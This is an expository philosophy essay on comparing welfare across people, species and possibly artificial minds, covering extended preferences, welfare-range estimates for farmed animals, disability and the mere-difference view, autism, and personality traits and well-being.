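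### Sympathy instead of empathy

Harsanyi wanted people to form extended preferences by imagining themselves in someone else's position. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, doubts that they always can. For example, Sue Dean, born in 1980, tries to decide whether she would rather be Cleopatra or Shakespeare. She could perhaps have been a queen or a playwright, but plausibly nobody could have been born many centuries before their actual birth. If so, she is comparing two impossible states of affairs. She could leave out the features she could not possibly have had, but some of those might matter to how well the life went.

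Adler's other worry is that people can prefer a package for reasons unrelated to welfare. Imagine five people with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. Someone who cares equally about all five might not mind which of them she was, since the distribution of incomes would be the same. Yet the person with $100,000 is better off, other things being equal. Someone might also think it morally better to be a wrongdoer who goes to prison than one who escapes, without thinking that prison is good for wrongdoers.

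Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy, which means caring about someone for that person's own sake. To decide which of two fates was better for Cleopatra, Sue asks which she would want for Cleopatra if she cared about nobody else, so she doesn't have to imagine being Cleopatra. This test doesn't work for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because Sue can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. For comparisons between people, Adler therefore asks her to judge which of them is better off.

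Adler proposes to explain who is better off by asking people who is better off. This may seem circular, but he compares it to explaining redness. We can say that an object is red if it looks red to normal observers, even though we have to mention red to describe how it looks. Greaves and Lederman point out that a judgement about who is better off is a belief, not a preference. Accepting Adler's proposal therefore means giving up on deriving comparisons of welfare from preferences alone. This does not count against the proposal itself, because people's considered judgements about Cleopatra and Shakespeare might be good evidence of who had the better life, even if their preferences do not determine it.

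Greaves and Lederman also think we can make sense of extended preferences without Adler's repair. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which a madman called Heimson believes he is David Hume. Heimson has a belief about himself, which he would express by saying "I am Hume", and he can have it without believing the absurd claim that Heimson is Hume. People can have preferences of this kind too, even when they know who they are, just as someone who is ill can prefer to be well. If this is right, Sue can prefer being Cleopatra to being Shakespeare even though she could not have been either.

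### Can we combine rankings that disagree?

Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that even if extended preferences make sense, people do not all share them. They then ask whether people's actual preferences, once corrected for ignorance and irrationality, could still determine who is better off. Two requirements seem hard to give up. The first is that if a person prefers one set of circumstances to another for herself, the one she prefers must be better for her; otherwise her preferences would not determine her welfare. The second is that if everyone prefers one package to another, the one they prefer must be better.

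Together these requirements can lead to a contradiction. We can see how by adapting Greaves and Lederman's argument to our placid and keen makeups. A keen person prefers an eventful life for herself, and a placid person prefers a quiet one. Suppose that both of them also admire people who live against their own temperament. They might rank the four packages like this:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
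|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen person | Placid, eventful | Keen, eventful | Keen, quiet | Placid, quiet |
| Placid person | Keen, quiet | Placid, quiet | Placid, eventful | Keen, eventful |

The keen person's preference about her own life makes keen-eventful better than keen-quiet. Both people prefer keen-quiet to placid-quiet, so keen-quiet is the better of those two. The placid person's preference about his own life makes placid-quiet better than placid-eventful. But both people prefer placid-eventful to keen-eventful, which makes the ranking circular. Neither person is inconsistent, and the contradiction appears only when we combine their preferences.

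To avoid this result, a defender of extended preferences could insist that rational people always agree about which circumstances are better for someone with a given makeup. The keen person would then have to accept that quiet is better for the placid. Greaves and Lederman see no reason why she must. In an example they take from Broome, Olga values intellectual achievement and Neil values high earnings. Olga may think so little of a banker's preferences that, if she had to have them, she would still rather live as an academic and leave them unsatisfied. Her view may be harsh, but it does not obviously rest on ignorance or confusion.

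The defender might reply that a fully informed person would know which lives are better and would never prefer against that knowledge. But then two lives are comparable only if no rational person strictly disagrees about them. If Olga and Neil remain rational when they disagree, we can't say that either life is better, and people disagree about so many pairs of lives that we could compare hardly any. If the defender instead requires rational preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly, all rational people will agree, but only because the defender has defined disagreement as irrational. A life is then better because rational people prefer it, and people are rational partly because they prefer the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those with true beliefs about mathematics.

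Adler suggests combining people's rankings with a Pooling Rule, on which one person is at least as well off as another if and only if everyone considering the two lives ranks them that way. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, object that a single person who regarded education as a curse would prevent us from saying that an educated life was better than an otherwise similar uneducated one. They also prove that many other rules have the same problem. Suppose that a rule respects unanimous preferences, treats everybody equally, never makes "better than" intransitive, works for a reasonably diverse set of preferences, and compares two lives only by how people rank those two. Then, over a range of lives wide enough to matter, everyone has a veto, because the rule can't make the second of two lives at least as good as the first if even one person strictly prefers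 the first.

Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition that a comparison of two lives depends only on how people rank those two. One simple rule that violates it gives each life points for its place in each person's ranking. Suppose an academic ranks three lives, from best to worst, as academic, monk, financial adviser, and an adviser ranks them as adviser, academic, monk. With two points for first place and one for second, the academic's life beats the adviser's by 3 to 2. If we leave out the monk's life, they tie. If we replace it with a gambler's, which the academic ranks last and the adviser ranks second, the adviser's life wins by 3 to 2. Including every possible life would make the result less arbitrary, but it would still be odd if academics were better off than advisers because of what both groups thought of monks.

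Greaves and Lederman reject extended preferences as a basis for comparing people, but they mention two other options for someone who thinks that preferences determine welfare. One is to say that two people are equally well off if their lives occupy the same place in their own rankings, which again treats everyone who has their favourite life as equally well off. The other is to accept basic facts about how strongly different people want things. A keen person could then gain more than a placid one from getting what she wants. But we would be comparing makeups by the strength of the desires they contain, and nobody would need a preference between being keen and being placid.

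### What people with different makeups can agree about

Despite these problems, people's extended preferences overlap. Suppose that Broome's academic and his financial adviser each rank four packages: a healthy academic, a healthy adviser, and an academic and an adviser who are in constant pain and unable to work, each with the matching characteristics. The academic ranks them in that order. The adviser also ranks both healthy lives above both painful ones, but prefers the adviser's life to the academic's within each pair. They therefore agree on four of the six comparisons and disagree only about which healthy life is better and which painful one is worse.

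The Pooling Rule partially orders these packages, including some with different makeups. For example, the healthy adviser is better off than the academic in pain, and even the academic thinks so. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, uses a similar structure, an incomplete ordering of "psychophysical states", to represent comparisons that people can make only approximately. Pivato argues that this structure fits our intuitions about comparing different people and about how a person's psychological identity changes over time.

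Consulting more people can't make such an ordering more complete, because under the Pooling Rule each new person can remove comparisons but never add any. If an ascetic joined the academic and the adviser and preferred every life of pain to every life of health, none of the four comparisons would remain. We might exclude the ascetic for being misinformed about pain, but if we excluded people simply for ranking pain too highly, we would be relying on our own view of what makes a life go well.

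Beings that have no extended preferences are even harder to include. A pig prefers some troughs to others, but as far as we know it has no preference between being a pig and being Socrates. We could ask what the pig would prefer if it understood the choice, but a pig that understood it would have a very different makeup. So when we use extended preferences to compare human and animal lives, we can usually consult only humans, and their agreement might just reflect what humans have in common.

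Agreement between people whose values differ is better evidence. The academic and the adviser disagree about the value of knowledge and money, so when they agree that constant pain makes a life worse, the reason is probably something about pain itself rather than their careers. If so, the academic in pain was worse off than the healthy adviser before anyone asked them which life they would prefer.

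## Are beings with greater mental capacities better off?

A being's capacity for welfare is how well and how badly its life can go, and its welfare range is the span between its best and worst states. Many philosophers believe that beings with richer minds have wider welfare ranges. If so, Socrates may be able to live a better life than any pig can. We can't ask a pig whether it would rather be Socrates, but we wouldn't need either one's opinion to know this, because we could compare what each is able to think and feel.

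### The case for a difference

Višak (2022), in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, calls the claim that beings with greater mental capacities are better off the "difference view". The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends this view, writing in 2019 that people are generally better off than animals, and chimpanzees better off than mosquitoes. Kagan uses "people" to mean beings with certain advanced cognitive capacities, whatever their species, so some apes and whales may be people and newborn humans are not. Kagan thinks the view explains why death usually harms a person more than a mouse, since the person loses a much better life.

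Kagan relies on an objective-list theory. According to Faria (2024), in *Capacity for Welfare Across Species*, a review of Višak's book, Kagan argues that beings with higher cognitive capacities can have goods such as friendship and achievement, which generally make them better off. This view might seem prejudiced, since a dog or a squirrel might rank the lives of its own species first. Kagan replies that an animal able to make such comparisons would itself be a person. He adds that a judgement isn't prejudiced just because only humans make it, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that new facts about animals would overturn his view.

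These replies don't explain why friendship and achievement belong on every being's list. Višak asks why a solitary animal should be worse off than a social animal because it lacks relationships. The solitary animal doesn't seem to be missing anything. A list theorist can insist that it is, but must then explain why the list contains the goods at which humans excel. Taylor made the same complaint about claims of human superiority.

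Greater capacities can also make a life worse, since the ability to form friendships makes a being capable of grief, and the ability to plan its future lets it dread what is coming. Beings with richer minds might have wider welfare ranges in both directions without having better lives. Kagan's claim that people are generally better off depends partly on how people actually live, so their capacities alone can't establish it.

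### The case for equality

Višak defends the equality view, which holds that all beings with welfare have the same capacity for it, however much their mental capacities differ. On this view, a being that is doing as well as it can is as well off as any being can be.

Suppose a pig has the best life a pig can have, while a human is 30% of the way from a neutral life to the best possible human life. On the equality view, the pig is much better off. On a version of the difference view that gives humans a maximum of 100 and pigs a maximum of 20, the human is better off, by 30 to 20.

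Višak finds support for equality in the way scientists study animal welfare. Mark Bracke compared farm animals by scoring how well their surroundings met each of their needs, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Laying hens in battery cages got 4 for food and water but only 2 for rest, because they had a wire floor and no perch. Averaged over all the needs Bracke included, the hens scored 2.16 and dairy cows at pasture scored 3.19. Bracke concluded that the cows were better off, and didn't adjust either score for the animal's intelligence.

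This is weak evidence for the equality view. Bracke's scale stops at 4 for every animal, so a hen and a cow with all their needs met would get the same score even if the cow were ten times happier. Višak acknowledges that animal welfare scientists take no explicit stance on whether capacities for welfare are equal.

Her evolutionary argument is more promising. As Faria reports it, pleasure and pain evolved to help animals choose beneficial actions. This function depends on how an animal's feelings about its options compare with one another. A mouse deciding whether to risk crossing an open floor for food needs feelings strong enough to make the choice, and so does a human deciding whether to change jobs. The human's decision doesn't seem to require stronger feelings than the mouse's.

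Faria objects that animals differ greatly in their senses, nervous systems and social lives, and that even humans vary in their sensitivity to pain, so we shouldn't expect all species to feel with the same intensity. Višak could reply that feelings serve the same function in every species, but eyes also serve the same function in hawks and moles, and hawks see much better. Faria also cites research suggesting that cognitive complexity increases intensity in some ways and reduces it in others, which fits the equality view, and that emotional complexity seems to widen the range, which counts against it.

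### Is a dog unfortunate not to be human?

McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, accepts that dogs have a lower level of welfare than humans normally do, but observes that we don't usually pity them for being dogs. One possible exception is the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who, according to a story McMahan repeats, would let his cat keep his favourite armchair because he pitied the cat for not being a person.

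To explain why most of us don't share this pity, McMahan distinguishes a being's level of welfare from its fortune, which is how that level compares with some standard. A dog may be flourishing at a level of welfare that would be very low for a human adult. It is hard to say what the standard is.

Most people seem to judge how fortunate a being is by the standard of its species, so that it is unfortunate if its welfare falls well below what the capacities normal for its species make possible. McMahan tests this with a "Superchimp", a chimpanzee genetically engineered to have the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces it to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. By the standard of its species it is no more unfortunate than they are, yet it seems to have suffered a terrible loss. McMahan then imagines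 that Superchimps breed until they outnumber ordinary chimpanzees. By this standard, the ordinary ones would become unfortunate without any change in their own lives, because they would now fall far below the norm for their species.

We could instead compare a being's welfare with what it might have had if born with the highest capacities possible for that individual. But if genetic engineering could raise a dog's capacities without replacing it with a different dog, this comparison would imply that every dog, and nearly every human, is unfortunate not to be a genius.

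McMahan prefers a standard based on the being's own capacities, including any it has lost and any it had the inborn potential to develop. The injured Superchimp is unfortunate because it once had more. An infant whose brain damage prevents it from developing is unfortunate too, but a healthy infant is not, because its chance to develop hasn't come yet. A contented dog is not unfortunate, and McMahan concludes that a human born without the potential for more than a dog's capacities need not be either. He admits that this conclusion conflicts with common sense. He also can't say exactly what counts as inborn potential. For example, if surgeons could add tissue to a dog's brain, it is unclear whether the dog would have the potential for human thought before the operation.

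McMahan allows that comparisons with others sometimes matter. For example, he doesn't consider himself unfortunate for being unable to fly, because nobody else can. Grau argues in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation* that McMahan's later account also allows for such comparisons, so it should accept species as one legitimate standard of deprivation.

We can also compare levels of welfare directly, without a standard set by a being's kind or potential. McMahan does this when he says that it is better to be a higher form of being, though not being one is no misfortune. We don't think ourselves unfortunate for not being gods, but gods might still have better lives than ours. So our lack of pity for dogs doesn't show that their lives are as good as human lives.

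The Superchimp is also a problem for the equality view. If its capacity for welfare is the same before and after the injury, and it is equally contented, then its level of welfare has not fallen. An equality theorist could accept that the animal has lost abilities but no welfare. This is consistent, but hard to believe about a human with a similar injury.

### What equality would require us to do for mice

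The choice between welfare and fortune matters a great deal to egalitarians. Suppose a human has a welfare level of 60 out of a possible 100, and a mouse has 4 out of a possible 5. The mouse has far lower welfare, so anyone who wants welfare to be more equal has a reason to help the mouse first.

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne called the general result the "Problematic Conclusion". Faria's essay *If you're an egalitarian, how come you're a speciesist?* explains that equality would require us to transfer large amounts of resources from humans to animals. We could raise the mouse's welfare by only one more unit before it reached its ceiling, which might limit how much we had to transfer. But Vallentyne also considers "radical enhancement", which would raise the ceiling itself, so we might have to give mice better minds.

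Vallentyne suggests avoiding this by equalising fortune, which he understands as welfare relative to cognitive capacities. The mouse has 80% of what it could have and the human only 60%, so the human now has the stronger claim. Faria objects that, among humans, the same reasoning would favour small benefits to people with great cognitive capacities over larger benefits to people with severe cognitive disabilities. We could treat everyone above some threshold of capacity alike, but Faria knows of no threshold that isn't arbitrary, and the interests of people below it would still count for less, which Faria finds hard to accept. Faria instead accepts the demanding conclusion, arguing that our obligations are so demanding because so many animals are so badly off.

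Kagan can also resist the transfers because he thinks a harm to a human is morally worse than an equally severe harm to a dog. This is a claim about moral status, not about how much welfare each can have. Lloyd argues in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* that our intuitions support this claim less than we might think.

On the equality view, the mouse at 80% of its potential is already better off than the human, so its limited mind gives it no special claim, though its short life might. Višak holds that longer lives allow more welfare in total, so a cat who is as happy as a human at every moment still has a worse life overall. She thinks egalitarians needn't worry about this, because we can't extend the natural lifespan of cats. Faria replies that Vallentyne's radical enhancement might extend it.

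People who care about total welfare rather than equality also need to know how efficiently different species turn resources into welfare, an idea O'Brien introduces in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*. Even if each animal's maximum welfare is low, a large population of them may contain more welfare than a smaller human population using the same resources. For example, if a hundred mice could live on what one human uses, and each mouse had a welfare level of 4 while the human had 60, the mice would have 400 units in total.

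### Estimating welfare ranges

Between May 2021 and October 2022, researchers at Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species relative to the human range. They assumed hedonism, so a being's range depends only on how intense its pleasures and pains can be. They also assumed that a being's worst state is as far below neutral as its best state is above it. They defined the "best" human state as the average welfare of an average human in full health, rather than the most intense pleasure a human could feel.

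Nobody can measure the intensity of an animal's feelings directly, so the researchers looked for other evidence. They began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as helping animals learn or weigh options. They then reviewed the scientific literature for more than 90 traits that might vary with the intensity of feeling if these theories are right. The traits included parental care and reversal learning, which is the ability to switch to a different behavior when the old one stops bringing a reward. The researchers used several models to turn the results into ranges, and computer simulations to combine the models. They also adjusted the results for how fast each species might experience time, and for the probability that it is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything.

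In the results, 1 stands for the human range:

| Species | Median | Interval from 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
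| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The figure for chickens compares how good and bad their experiences can be at a given moment with how good and bad ours can be. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one human, and we have to consider lifespan separately. If an animal had half the human range and lived for 10 years, a human who lived for 80 would have 16 times its capacity for welfare over a lifetime.

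The main use of the estimates is to compare improvements. Suppose that humans range from −50 to 50 and chickens from −5 to 5, and that moving a hen out of a cage raises her average welfare from −2.5 to −1.25. She gains 1.25 units, which is 2.5% of the 50 units between a neutral human life and a healthy one. Forty hens kept out of cages for a year would together gain as much as one person gains from an extra year of healthy life. This result depends on the chickens' range being symmetric around zero. If it ran from −9 to 1, it would be the same size, but a caged hen halfway to the minimum would be at −4.5, and halving her suffering would gain her 2.25 units.

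The table is not a reliable ranking of how intensely animals feel. The intervals are so wide that the one for shrimp runs from zero to more than the human range. The figures also combine intensity with the chance that the animal feels anything. If a silkworm had a 10% chance of being sentient, and a range of 0.02 if it were, its expected range would be 0.002. The researchers also counted missing research against an animal, which lowers the scores further. They suspect that this is largely why fish score lower than pigs and chickens. The medians give bees wider ranges than salmon, which the researchers find implausible.

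The researchers are more confident about some broad claims. Assuming hedonism and sentience, they give a 70% probability that none of the four vertebrates has a welfare range more than twice as wide as another's, and a 65% probability that all four ranges are within a factor of ten of the human range. They give a 60% probability that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of the four vertebrates' ranges. They call the estimates placeholders, and think rejecting hedonism might reduce them by about two-thirds but not by much more.

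The estimates don't refute Višak, because the researchers left out a model on which all welfare ranges are equal. They left it out because critics could have accused them of favouring animals for including it. Fischer, who wrote up the estimates, says in *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* that if the method had implied that chickens and humans can have about the same amount of welfare at any moment, this result alone wouldn't be a good reason to reject hedonism or the use of indirect evidence.

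### The two otters

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, describes a problem with comparing welfare even between two animals of the same species. Browning used to work with two otters, Paddy and Sneezy. Suppose we give each of them some crayfish, measure their calls and heart rates, and combine the results into a score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Paddy may be enjoying the meal more, or she may just show her enjoyment more, and the measurements fit either explanation.

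Measuring the otters in other situations doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Paddy's scores range from 15 in the worst conditions to 350 in the best, and Sneezy's from 2 to 180. If we assume they have the same capacity for welfare, we can treat their highest scores as equally good and their lowest as equally bad. Their scores for the crayfish are then both a little over halfway up their own scales, so they enjoy it about equally. If we assume instead that the same score always reflects the same feeling, Paddy enjoys the crayfish twice as much and has a wider welfare range.

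Browning thinks evidence can support either assumption. Similar brain structures and a shared evolutionary history give some reason to believe that two animals have similar capacities. If similar mechanisms produce a response in both animals, there is some reason to believe that the response reflects the same feeling in both. If many different kinds of response suggest a stronger feeling in one animal, it is less likely that the animal is simply more expressive.

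This evidence is much better for comparing two otters than for comparing an otter with a lungfish. Prey animals often hide their pain, and the same behaviour can mean different things in different species. For example, mice urinate and defecate in a new place to mark it, but rats do so because they are afraid. Browning also observes that the few welfare scientists who have written about comparing species, including Bracke, tend to assume equal capacities without justification. Višak therefore can't cite their practice as independent evidence for this assumption.

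### Fine distinctions and intense feelings

Even if we knew how many levels of pleasure and pain an animal could tell apart, we wouldn't know how intense the strongest were. A medical thermometer has greater acuity than an oven thermometer but a narrower range. It shows tenths of a degree but stops a little above 40°C, while an oven thermometer may be marked only every 50 degrees and go up to 300. Similarly, one animal might distinguish a thousand levels of mild discomfort and never feel anything worse, while another might feel either nothing or agony.

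This matters because much of the evidence about welfare ranges concerns how complex an animal's decisions are. Suppose an insect has only two levels of bad feeling. Mild hunger and the fear of drowning are both at the lower level, and starvation is at the higher one. The insect may risk drowning for a meal it doesn't badly need. Evolution could correct this by adding a level between these two for the fear of drowning, so that it felt worse than mild hunger. Or it could move the fear of drowning up to starvation's current level and make starvation feel even worse. Either change would help the insect make better decisions, but only the second would widen its welfare range.

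Acuity and range may be connected. An animal whose hunger hurt more than necessary might forget to drink, and intense feelings might use more energy than mild ones, so evolution might keep feelings no stronger than an animal's decisions require. But an animal about to starve should ignore almost everything but food, and nobody knows whether agony takes more energy than discomfort. We can't infer from an octopus's skill at solving problems that it can suffer more than a shrimp, or from a shrimp's simplicity that its suffering is mild.

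### Minds made of different materials

In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo (2023) ask whether we could ever compare the welfare of animals with that of artificial minds, if such minds come to have welfare. They first show how a comparison between two animals would work if we knew their welfare ranges. Suppose an elephant's welfare can range from −0.9 to 0.9 and an ant's from −0.009 to 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it can be has a welfare level of −0.09. An ant that is 50% as badly off as it can be has one of −0.0045, so the elephant is worse off.

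To estimate such ranges, we rely on what elephants and ants have in common. Their feelings, if ants have any, probably have broadly similar origins, structures and functions. An artificial system might share none of these with us. Even if we found that animals with more processing power had more intense feelings, we couldn't assume that the same processing power in a computer would produce equally intense feelings. Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to compare even animals of different species. Christine Korsgaard argues that we can judge each life only by the standards of its own form of life, so we can say that one elephant is better off than another but not that it is better off than an ant.

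Fischer and Sebo are cautiously optimistic. People once thought it was impossible to compare welfare between humans, and then between species, but researchers developed methods that are good enough for some purposes. Artificial minds, unlike ants, might also be able to tell us how they feel. They think it is reasonable to distrust such testimony now, but expect that we might eventually have some reason to believe it. Browning's problem would remain, though, because a human and an artificial mind that both rate a pain 9 out of 10 might mean very different intensities.

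Some decisions don't require us to compare intensities. If a policy would make life better for both an elephant and an artificial mind, we don't need to know which would gain more.

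## Are some human temperaments worse to have, and can they be changed?

Philosophers disagree about whether people who are deaf, autistic or anxious by nature are worse off because of it. Humans should still be easier to compare with one another than with elephants or artificial minds, because they have similar brains and most can describe how they feel.

Philosophers have argued most about disability. According to *How Disability Affects Well-being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Peter Singer holds that disabled people typically have worse lives than non-disabled people. Elizabeth Barnes holds that disability is a "mere difference", meaning that it doesn't by itself make a person worse off, although barriers and stigma often do. Barnes defends this view only for physical disabilities, but similar arguments apply to psychological makeups. Some conditions that count as disabilities, such as major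 depression, are also part of a person's makeup if they last.

### What the mere-difference view denies

Barnes (2016), in *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, complains that critics make her view more extreme than it is. She doesn't claim that disabled people are never at a disadvantage, or that prejudice causes every disadvantage they have. She has limited mobility and would be worse than most people at running and lifting in any society. But she denies that such disadvantages systematically lower a person's overall welfare.

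Her opponents hold the bad-difference view, which Crawley (2022), in *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, interprets as the claim that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. Many philosophers add that this would be true even without discrimination. That is hard to check because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) points out, a society could be free of discrimination in many ways, and the same disability might be harmful in some of these societies and harmless in others.

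Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue that disability reduces a person's good options. A hearing person can listen to classical music and also learn sign language, but a deaf person can't listen to the music. Barnes replies that they overlook experiences that only Deaf people have. She also denies that having more options always makes a life better. Dickens's Scrooge has far more options than his clerk Bob Cratchit, but we don't assume he is better off.

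Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman add that people can usually get the same good in several ways. A blind person might get as much aesthetic pleasure from music as a sighted person gets from music and painting together. But having fewer ways to get a good makes a person less secure. Someone who loves both sunsets and symphonies can still enjoy one if they lose the other.

McMahan thinks this kind of reply is incomplete. Someone who had every disability at once would surely be badly off, and he infers that each disability must be somewhat bad on its own. This doesn't follow. A town with five bridges might lose one without much inconvenience, but it would be in serious trouble if it lost all five.

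### If a condition is neutral, may we cause it?

Critics of the mere-difference view also argue that if being disabled were no worse than not being disabled, it would be permissible to make someone disabled. They hold that this is clearly impermissible, and conclude that the view is false. A related argument is that the view would make it wrong to cure a disability. Barnes (2014) rejects both arguments in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability*.

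She answers that causing a disability can be wrong even if being disabled is neutral. Making someone disabled without their consent interferes with their life. It is also risky, because they may not like being disabled. Even someone who ends up equally well off has to give up old habits and learn new ones, which can be painful and expensive. Similarly, it would be wrong to move a stranger's belongings to another house while she was out, even if the new house was just as good.

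Kahane and Savulescu look for cases that these explanations don't cover. Suppose a bystander sees that someone is unknowingly at risk of becoming disabled and does nothing. The bystander hasn't interfered with anyone, but still seems to have acted wrongly. Barnes replies that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled isn't, so the bystander should prevent it if they easily can.

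A fetus is a harder case for Barnes because it has no established way of life to lose. Kahane and Savulescu think it would be wrong for a pregnant woman to take thalidomide for morning sickness, knowing that it would deform her child's limbs, or to take a drug that would make the child deaf and blind. Barnes agrees that knowingly causing a fetus to become disabled is wrong, but thinks the mere-difference view can explain why. She also objects that thalidomide is a poor test, because about 40% of the affected infants died within a year.

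Some people will feel that causing disability is wrong even when none of Barnes's explanations applies. She suspects they feel this because they already believe disability is bad, in which case their intuition can't support that belief. Kahane and Savulescu reply in *Disability and mere difference* that there is nothing improper about using such intuitions. Philosophers often use intuitions as evidence, for example when they object that utilitarianism could require torturing an innocent person. Barnes thinks disability calls for more caution, because people have often wrongly dismissed what a marginalised group said about its own welfare, as they did with gay people in the 1950s, causing great harm.

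Causing a condition can be wrong for so many reasons that we can learn little from this about how well people with the condition live. For example, it would be just as wrong to secretly give a sociable person a pill that made her solitary as to give a solitary person one that made him sociable, even though the two temperaments can't each be worse than the other.

### Conditions that help some people and harm others

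Campbell and Stramondo (2017) argue in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being* that most disabilities are neutral in themselves, and they reject the view that disability is typically bad for people. They think blindness is not a basic harm in the way agony is. But they don't think disability is neutral in every sense, because it strongly influences what people do and how others treat them, which can make one person's life better and another's worse.

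Suppose a disability had a 40% chance of making a person worse off, a 40% chance of making them better off and a 20% chance of making no difference. The disability would then be neither likely to be bad, nor likely to be good, nor likely to be neutral.

Averages can also be misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of two life-saving operations. One leaves every patient with moderately restricted movement. The other has no bad effect on 98% of patients but leaves 2% paralysed and in severe chronic pain. The average harm might be about the same, but a cautious patient could reasonably prefer the first.

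Most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people expect. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Avram Hiller's 2023 review of the research found that disabled people rate their well-being somewhat lower than other people do in most studies, and much lower in the case of certain disabilities. The review therefore doesn't support some philosophers' conclusion that disability makes no difference to how people rate their lives. Hiller also argues that discrimination doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, but he found strong evidence that most disabled people have good lives.

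These ratings are hard to interpret because people who become disabled often adapt. They may learn new skills, compare themselves with different people, or get used to discomfort. If the discomfort then hurts less, a hedonist will count this as a real improvement. An objective-list theorist might say that the person is merely content with less. Some philosophers call preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting to limited options. Barnes warns against dismissing disabled people's satisfaction in this way without independent evidence that their lives are worse.

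The claim that a condition is neutral in itself is less plausible for some conditions than for others. Campbell and Stramondo make an exception for conditions that essentially involve pain. In *The Complicated but Plain Relationship of Intellectual Disability and Well-being*, James Gould tests their view against intellectual disability, which he argues tends to be harmful.

### Autism and the good life

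Autism is harder to judge by ordinary standards because it affects what a person enjoys and how they relate to other people. Rodogno, Krause-Jensen and Ashcroft (2016), in *'Autism and the good life'*, write as parents of autistic children as well as philosophers. They think many parents want their children to have interesting, well-paid work, good friends, a loving partner, a family and a long, healthy life. They call this the Standard Model and doubt that it fits every autistic person.

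The question affects how parents treat their children. Many autistic children rock, hum or flap their hands, and other children may shun them for it. A parent could try to train this behaviour away, but the training takes a lot of time that the child could spend on things she enjoys. It might be worthwhile if she would later benefit from the life described in the Standard Model. If she wouldn't, she may be giving up present happiness without gaining anything later.

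Rodogno and colleagues think philosophers are poorly placed to say which is true. Philosophers usually start from intuitions about what makes a life good, such as friendship or achievement, and build a theory to fit those intuitions, few of which come from autistic people. Robeyns (2016), in *Conceptualising Well-Being for Autistic Persons*, also notes that philosophers of well-being have written hardly anything about autistic lives. Chapman and Carel (2022), in *Neurodiversity, epistemic injustice, and the good human life*, argue that because the usual picture of a good life leaves out autistic ways of being happy, people can recognise someone as autistic or as thriving, but not as both.

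Rodogno and colleagues propose to start by finding out what makes autistic people happy and unhappy. By happiness they mean a lasting emotional state of calm, engagement and good cheer, not a series of pleasant sensations. Happiness in this sense is evidence that the things a person cares about are going well. Between 40% and 65% of autistic people have difficulty identifying their own emotions, so researchers can't rely entirely on what they report. But people who know someone well can often see that they are anxious or depressed. Rodogno and colleagues expect this method to tell us more about what makes autistic lives go badly than about what makes them go well.

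This approach allows autistic people to have goods of their own, but it counts anxiety and depression as signs of trouble in everyone. Some makeups can therefore be compared. If an autistic child is anxious because her school forbids her to rock, the school should change its rules. But if a person is anxious wherever he lives and whatever he does, his makeup is more likely to be the cause.

### Do some temperaments make people happier?

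Psychologists often describe personality using five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and feel bad. Extraversion is a tendency to be outgoing, conscientiousness to be reliable and organised, agreeableness to be kind and forgiving, and openness to be imaginative and curious.

A 2020 meta-analysis of 462 studies, with 334,567 participants, examined how these traits correlated with well-being. It averaged the correlations over nine measures, including life satisfaction, good and bad moods, and a sense of purpose. *The Well-Being Benefits of Person-Culture Match Are Contingent on Basic Personality Traits* (Gebauer, Eck and colleagues, 2020) used online questionnaires from 2,672,820 people in 102 countries to estimate how strongly each trait predicted self-esteem when the other traits were held constant.

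| Trait | Average correlation with well-being in the meta-analysis | Association with self-esteem in Gebauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| Extraversion | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Openness | 0.19 | 0.12 |

A correlation of −0.46 between neuroticism and well-being is large for a personality trait. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who is less neurotic than most people has about a 65% chance of having above-average well-being, so many people don't fit the pattern. Agreeableness is a less consistent advantage. Agreeable people report higher well-being on average, but they have slightly lower self-esteem than less agreeable people who are otherwise similar.

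Part of the correlation with neuroticism may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Replication Index's *Personality and Subjective Well-Being* (2022) points out that some people describe everything about themselves favourably. They rate themselves as both calmer and more satisfied than they are, which makes calmness and satisfaction seem more closely connected. People may also use the scale differently, just as one of Browning's otters may only have been more expressive than the other.

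The measures overlap as well. People are asked whether they worry a lot on a neuroticism questionnaire and how often they have felt nervous on a mood questionnaire, so it is hardly surprising that the answers agree. This is a problem only for showing that neuroticism causes harm beyond the bad feelings themselves. If feeling bad is itself bad for people, a makeup that disposes them to feel bad is worse in that respect, much as a condition that essentially involves pain is.

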